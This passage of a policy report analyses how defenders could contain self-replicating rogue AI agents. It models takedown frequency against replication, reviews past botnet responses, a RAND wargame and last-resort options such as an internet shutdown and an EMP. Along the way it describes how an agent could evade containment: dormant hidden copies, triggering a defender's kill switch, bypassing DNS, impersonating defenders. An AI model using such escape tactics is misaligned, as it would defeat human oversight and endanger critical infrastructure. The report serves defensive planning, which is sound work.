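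MalwareTech's argument is most convincing for a company that is willing and able to secure its own network. Takedowns are needed largely because many owners don't secure theirs. Six years after defenders sinkholed Conficker, many machines were still infected, but they did limited harm because they could not reach its author. If each machine had been able to run an agent with its own model, the sinkholes would not have stopped the agents, and defenders would have had to rely on owners who had already left their machines infected for six years.

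## How fast and how complete a coalition against agents would have to be

An agent that can copy itself to new machines may replace its losses while defenders are still preparing their next operation. Repeated takedowns reduce the number of copies only if each one removes more copies than the survivors can make before the next.

### Removal and regrowth

A simple model relates these three quantities. It is illustrative arithmetic, not a published forecast, and nobody has measured its inputs for an agent at large. Suppose each operation removes a share f of the copies, and the survivors double in number every d days. If T days pass between operations, each cycle multiplies the number of copies by

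(1 − f) × 2^(T/d)

The population shrinks only if this is less than 1, which means that

T < d × log2(1/(1 − f))

Here log2(x) is the number of doublings it takes to grow from 1 to x.

| Share removed | Survivors per 1,000 copies | Operations must come less than this far apart | If copies double every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 1 doubling time | 7 days |
| 90% | 100 | 3.3 doubling times | 23 days |
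| 99% | 10 | 6.6 doubling times | 47 days |
| 99.9% | 1 | 10 doubling times | 70 days |

To remove 99 per cent of an agent's copies instead of 90, defenders have to find nine out of ten of the copies they would otherwise have missed, and those are probably the best hidden. This leaves a tenth as many survivors, but they need only 3.3 doublings to make up the difference. Slowing the agent's growth is often a better use of effort. If limits on computing power made copies take twice as long to multiply, defenders could wait twice as long between operations, whatever share of copies each operation removed.

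Defenders also need to leave much less time between operations than the limit allows. If 1,000 copies double every ten days and each operation removes 90 per cent of them, the limit is 33 days. If defenders strike every 30 days, the first operation leaves 100 copies, which grow to 800 before the second cuts them to 80. At that rate, defenders would need 22 operations over 21 months to bring the expected number below one. If they strike every ten days, they would need four operations over 30 days.

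The supply of suitable hardware limits an agent's growth. Defenders who removed 90 per cent of SQL Slammer infections at a time would have had to act every 28 seconds to keep up with the worm, but Slammer ran out of new systems to infect within minutes. The model ignores this limit, so it may be too pessimistic about an agent that has already taken most of the machines it can use.

Assuming that f stays the same may be too optimistic. The copies that survive an operation are likely to be the ones its methods could not find, so repeating the operation may remove a smaller share. An agent could also change its methods between operations, as botnet operators did. But defenders learn too, and one captured copy may help them find others.

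Removing every copy would end the regrowth, but defenders may find it hard to confirm that none remain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) warns that an agent might leave dormant copies on scattered devices and restart when defenders relax. The paper distinguishes containment, which denies an agent the hardware, networks and power it needs, from neutralisation, which eliminates the threat. In the model, containment makes d longer and neutralisation makes f larger. If defenders restored normal service before removing every copy, the remaining copies would start to multiply again.

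### What past response times could have matched

The table below applies the model to response times from earlier operations, assuming defenders needed that long for every round. The number of copies would fall only if the copies took longer to double than the times in the last two columns.

| Response | Time taken | Doubling time, if 90% removed | Doubling time, if 99% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
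| Microsoft's removal of some TrickBot servers | Up to 3 hours | 54 minutes | 27 minutes |
| Hugging Face's lockout of the agents | 46 hours | 14 hours | 7 hours |
| Anthropic's investigation and bans in the GTG-1002 case | About 10 days | 3 days | 1.5 days |
| Conficker's release to the coalition's announcement | 83 days | 25 days | 12.5 days |
| Shortest gap between the main rounds of Operation Endgame | 147 days | 44 days | 22 days |
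| GameOver Zeus's appearance to its takedown | 2 years 9 months | 10 months | 5 months |

Nobody knows how fast an agent would spread across real networks. The experimental worm built by Guan and colleagues took about five days to reach half of a 33-machine network, which means it doubled about every 30 hours if it started from one machine. At that rate, if defenders needed ten days for each round of removals, the number of copies would have kept growing even if they removed 99 per cent each time. Defenders as fast as Hugging Face would have reduced the number by removing 90 per cent each time. An agent might spread more slowly on defended networks, though a more capable model might spread faster.

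The quickest times in the table come from the easiest situations. Hugging Face was protecting its own servers and needed nobody's permission. Operations that required many independent organisations took months or years. A slow start also makes the task larger, since a single copy that doubled every week would become about 3,700 copies in 83 days.

### Where the time went

Analysis caused some of the longest delays, especially with peer-to-peer botnets. AI tools are most likely to help with this step, as when one helped Hugging Face decode the agents' data. Commercial models had refused much of that work, so developers could agree in advance which defenders may use their models for it.

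Funding problems delayed the response to Conficker more than analysis did. Nobody asked ICANN for help with the cost of registering domain names until 68 days after the worm appeared, and the coalition went public 15 days after that. A standing fund, or an agreement to waive fees in an emergency, could have saved much of that time.

Legal delays are harder to shorten safely. Microsoft's first order against TrickBot was largely out of date by the time the company announced the operation. AI tools could keep a list of servers current and draft the court papers, but a judge would still have to consider the request. Courts could settle in advance what evidence they need and whether an order may cover replacement servers. Hosting companies could write emergency suspension into their contracts. But faster orders leave less time to find mistakes like the one at No-IP.

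Trust takes time to build, as it did among the competing companies that pursued Conficker, and AI tools can do little to speed that up. A hostile agent could undermine trust by impersonating a defender and asking hosting companies to disconnect innocent customers. Before an emergency, organisations would need to have verified contacts and a separate way to reach them.

None of these causes explains the 23 days between OpenAI's alert of 27 June and the halt of its test. The alert had reached the company's responders, so more detection tools would not have helped much without a rule about who must stop a test and when.

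### Who would act

Several kinds of organisation could contribute to a response, but each has limited powers.

| Organisation | What it can do | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Incident response teams | Warn owners, share technical details and coordinate repairs | Generally cannot order anyone to disconnect a machine |
| Europol | Bring national police forces together and share information among them | Cannot make arrests or seize servers itself |
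| FBI, with a court's approval | Search infected computers across the United States under one warrant | The warrant does not cover computers abroad |
| AI developers | Close accounts and stop models on their own systems | Cannot stop published or stolen weights running elsewhere |
| Cloud providers | Suspend customers and disconnect their own hardware | Have no control over other companies' hardware |

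Companies would probably act first, because they can usually do so without a warrant. The coalition would need police and courts where a company refused to act or the agent was running on hijacked computers. Nobody in the table could alone stop an agent that had spread across several countries and companies.

Gruetzemacher favours circuit breakers for AI systems that get out of control by accident. These are automatic cut-offs like those that halt trading on a stock exchange. For an agent that resists control, he proposes steps of increasing severity, from isolating particular systems to shutting down networks and, in the worst case, power supplies. Authorities would have to approve each step. He thinks companies and governments could install circuit breakers now without much political difficulty. That seems plausible within one company, but a breaker that cut off many companies' customers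 would need a very low rate of false alarms.

New rules may give governments more influence over hardware. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). China objected. Such restrictions could make it harder for an agent to rent chips.

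An agent could run in the United States and China at once, and neither country's police can act in the other without permission. In September 2026 the two governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Their statements, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), describe the channel in nearly the same words. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026).

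The details were still missing two months later. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said each side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. But EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) noted that public statements did not specify who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert. An investor quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* asked whether an "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled intrusion or a market crash.

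The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, when Xi Jinping called for closer coordination on AI safety risks. Bessent later said they had agreed that people must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reported that no written statement included this.

Even a basic channel between the American and Chinese governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. In an article quoted by The Straits Times, the researcher Christopher LaRoche pointed out that if agents entered sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that it was not attacking. A warning could help, but it would not oblige either government to disconnect anything.

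### RAND's Robot Insurgency game

RAND, an American research institute, tested how officials and analysts might handle that uncertainty. It ran a two-hour game called Robot Insurgency four times over two months, beginning in spring 2025. Participants played senior national security officials advising the president. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) lists 50 players, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts.

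The game began with a huge cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. Players' advice depended heavily on whom they suspected. If China had done it, they considered it an act of war and wanted to guard against a Chinese move elsewhere, for example in the Taiwan Strait. If an uncontrolled agent had done it, they wanted China's help to lock down networks quickly. They did not think the United States could do both.

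In the second half, set a week later, players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents had spread worldwide and were taking over factories. They did not communicate, and nobody knew their goals.

In all four runs, players then wanted to attack the agents but did not know how. Their suggestions ranged from isolating an infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons, which damage electronics. They also wanted to shut down the systems most at risk, but doubted the government could do so. It would need to know which systems were in use, and it would need help from the companies that made and ran them, some of which were abroad. Players wanted backups for services such as finance, food and health care because they expected some infrastructure to be beyond repair.

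Every group thought cooperation with China was vital and wanted a back channel set up before any crisis. One group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the telephone and data networks that governments would use to coordinate. Two groups disagreed about what to ask of the public. Some players thought civilians might have to destroy dangerous machines, while others feared that the public would destroy equipment needed for the recovery.

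Players spent much of the game asking for plans and tools they thought the United States lacked. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible once the agents had spread so far. But RAND's designers had chosen how far the agents spread, so the game cannot show how likely such a crisis is or whether any of the proposed responses would work.

Defenders may have to act before investigators can finish their work. If copies of an agent doubled every day, a week's delay would multiply them by 128. Players identified some measures that made sense whoever was responsible, including strengthening critical infrastructure's defences and isolating data centres that might be compromised. Governments could prepare these measures in advance and begin them while investigators were still looking for the source.

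### Three last resorts

Vermeer (2025), one of the researchers behind the game, later examined what the United States might do if an agent had spread worldwide and threatened a catastrophe. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* considers three measures that could have worldwide effect and that the United States might carry out alone at short notice. It finds serious problems with all three.

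Defenders could release an AI that breaks into infected machines and removes the agent. It could copy itself, so it might work as fast as the agent spread. It could also run on whole data centres, while the agent might have only stolen computing power. But an AI independent enough to defeat the agent might also escape human control, and restrictions to prevent that might make it too weak to win. Vermeer also considers "digital vermin", programs that copy themselves and use up the computing power the agent needs. Defenders could remove them afterwards with a built-in kill switch, but the agent might find the switch and use it first.

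**Shutting down parts of the internet.** Vermeer examines three ways to do this:

- The large networks that carry international traffic could stop announcing the routes to their addresses. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but many of these networks are outside the United States, and automatic systems might reverse the change.
- Twelve organisations run the 13 root servers at the top of the domain name system, and nine of them have their headquarters in the United States. If they all shut down, most name lookups would probably fail after about a day, when stored copies of the records expired. An agent could avoid the problem by using numerical addresses.
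- Workers could disconnect the buildings where networks exchange traffic and the landing points of undersea cables. Closing the 10 to 20 largest exchanges and some key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchanges, as well as private and satellite links, so the agent might still find a route.

A shutdown could slow the spread of copies but would not remove existing ones. Defenders would have to find those without using the internet, and hospitals, banks and other services could fail in the meantime. In the model, d would get longer, but the time defenders needed between operations might also get longer.

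The United States could detonate nuclear weapons high above the ground to damage the electronics below with an electromagnetic pulse. Vermeer estimates that each detonation would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Even then, the agent might survive, because a metal-sided building without windows reduces the field inside about tenfold, and data centres may have similar protection. The pulses could also wreck power grids that people would need to survive and fight back. Other nuclear powers might mistake the detonations for an attack and retaliate.

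Vermeer considers specialised AI tools more likely to work than the other options, but still highly speculative. He concludes that prevention is essential and that countries should plan together before a crisis.

His results partly reflect his choice to look for a measure that one country could carry out quickly and everywhere. This excluded local steps such as cutting power to particular data centres or separating networks. If many countries took such steps at once, they might contain an agent with much less damage, but they would need to have agreed beforehand who could give the order, what evidence would justify it and who would pay for a mistake.
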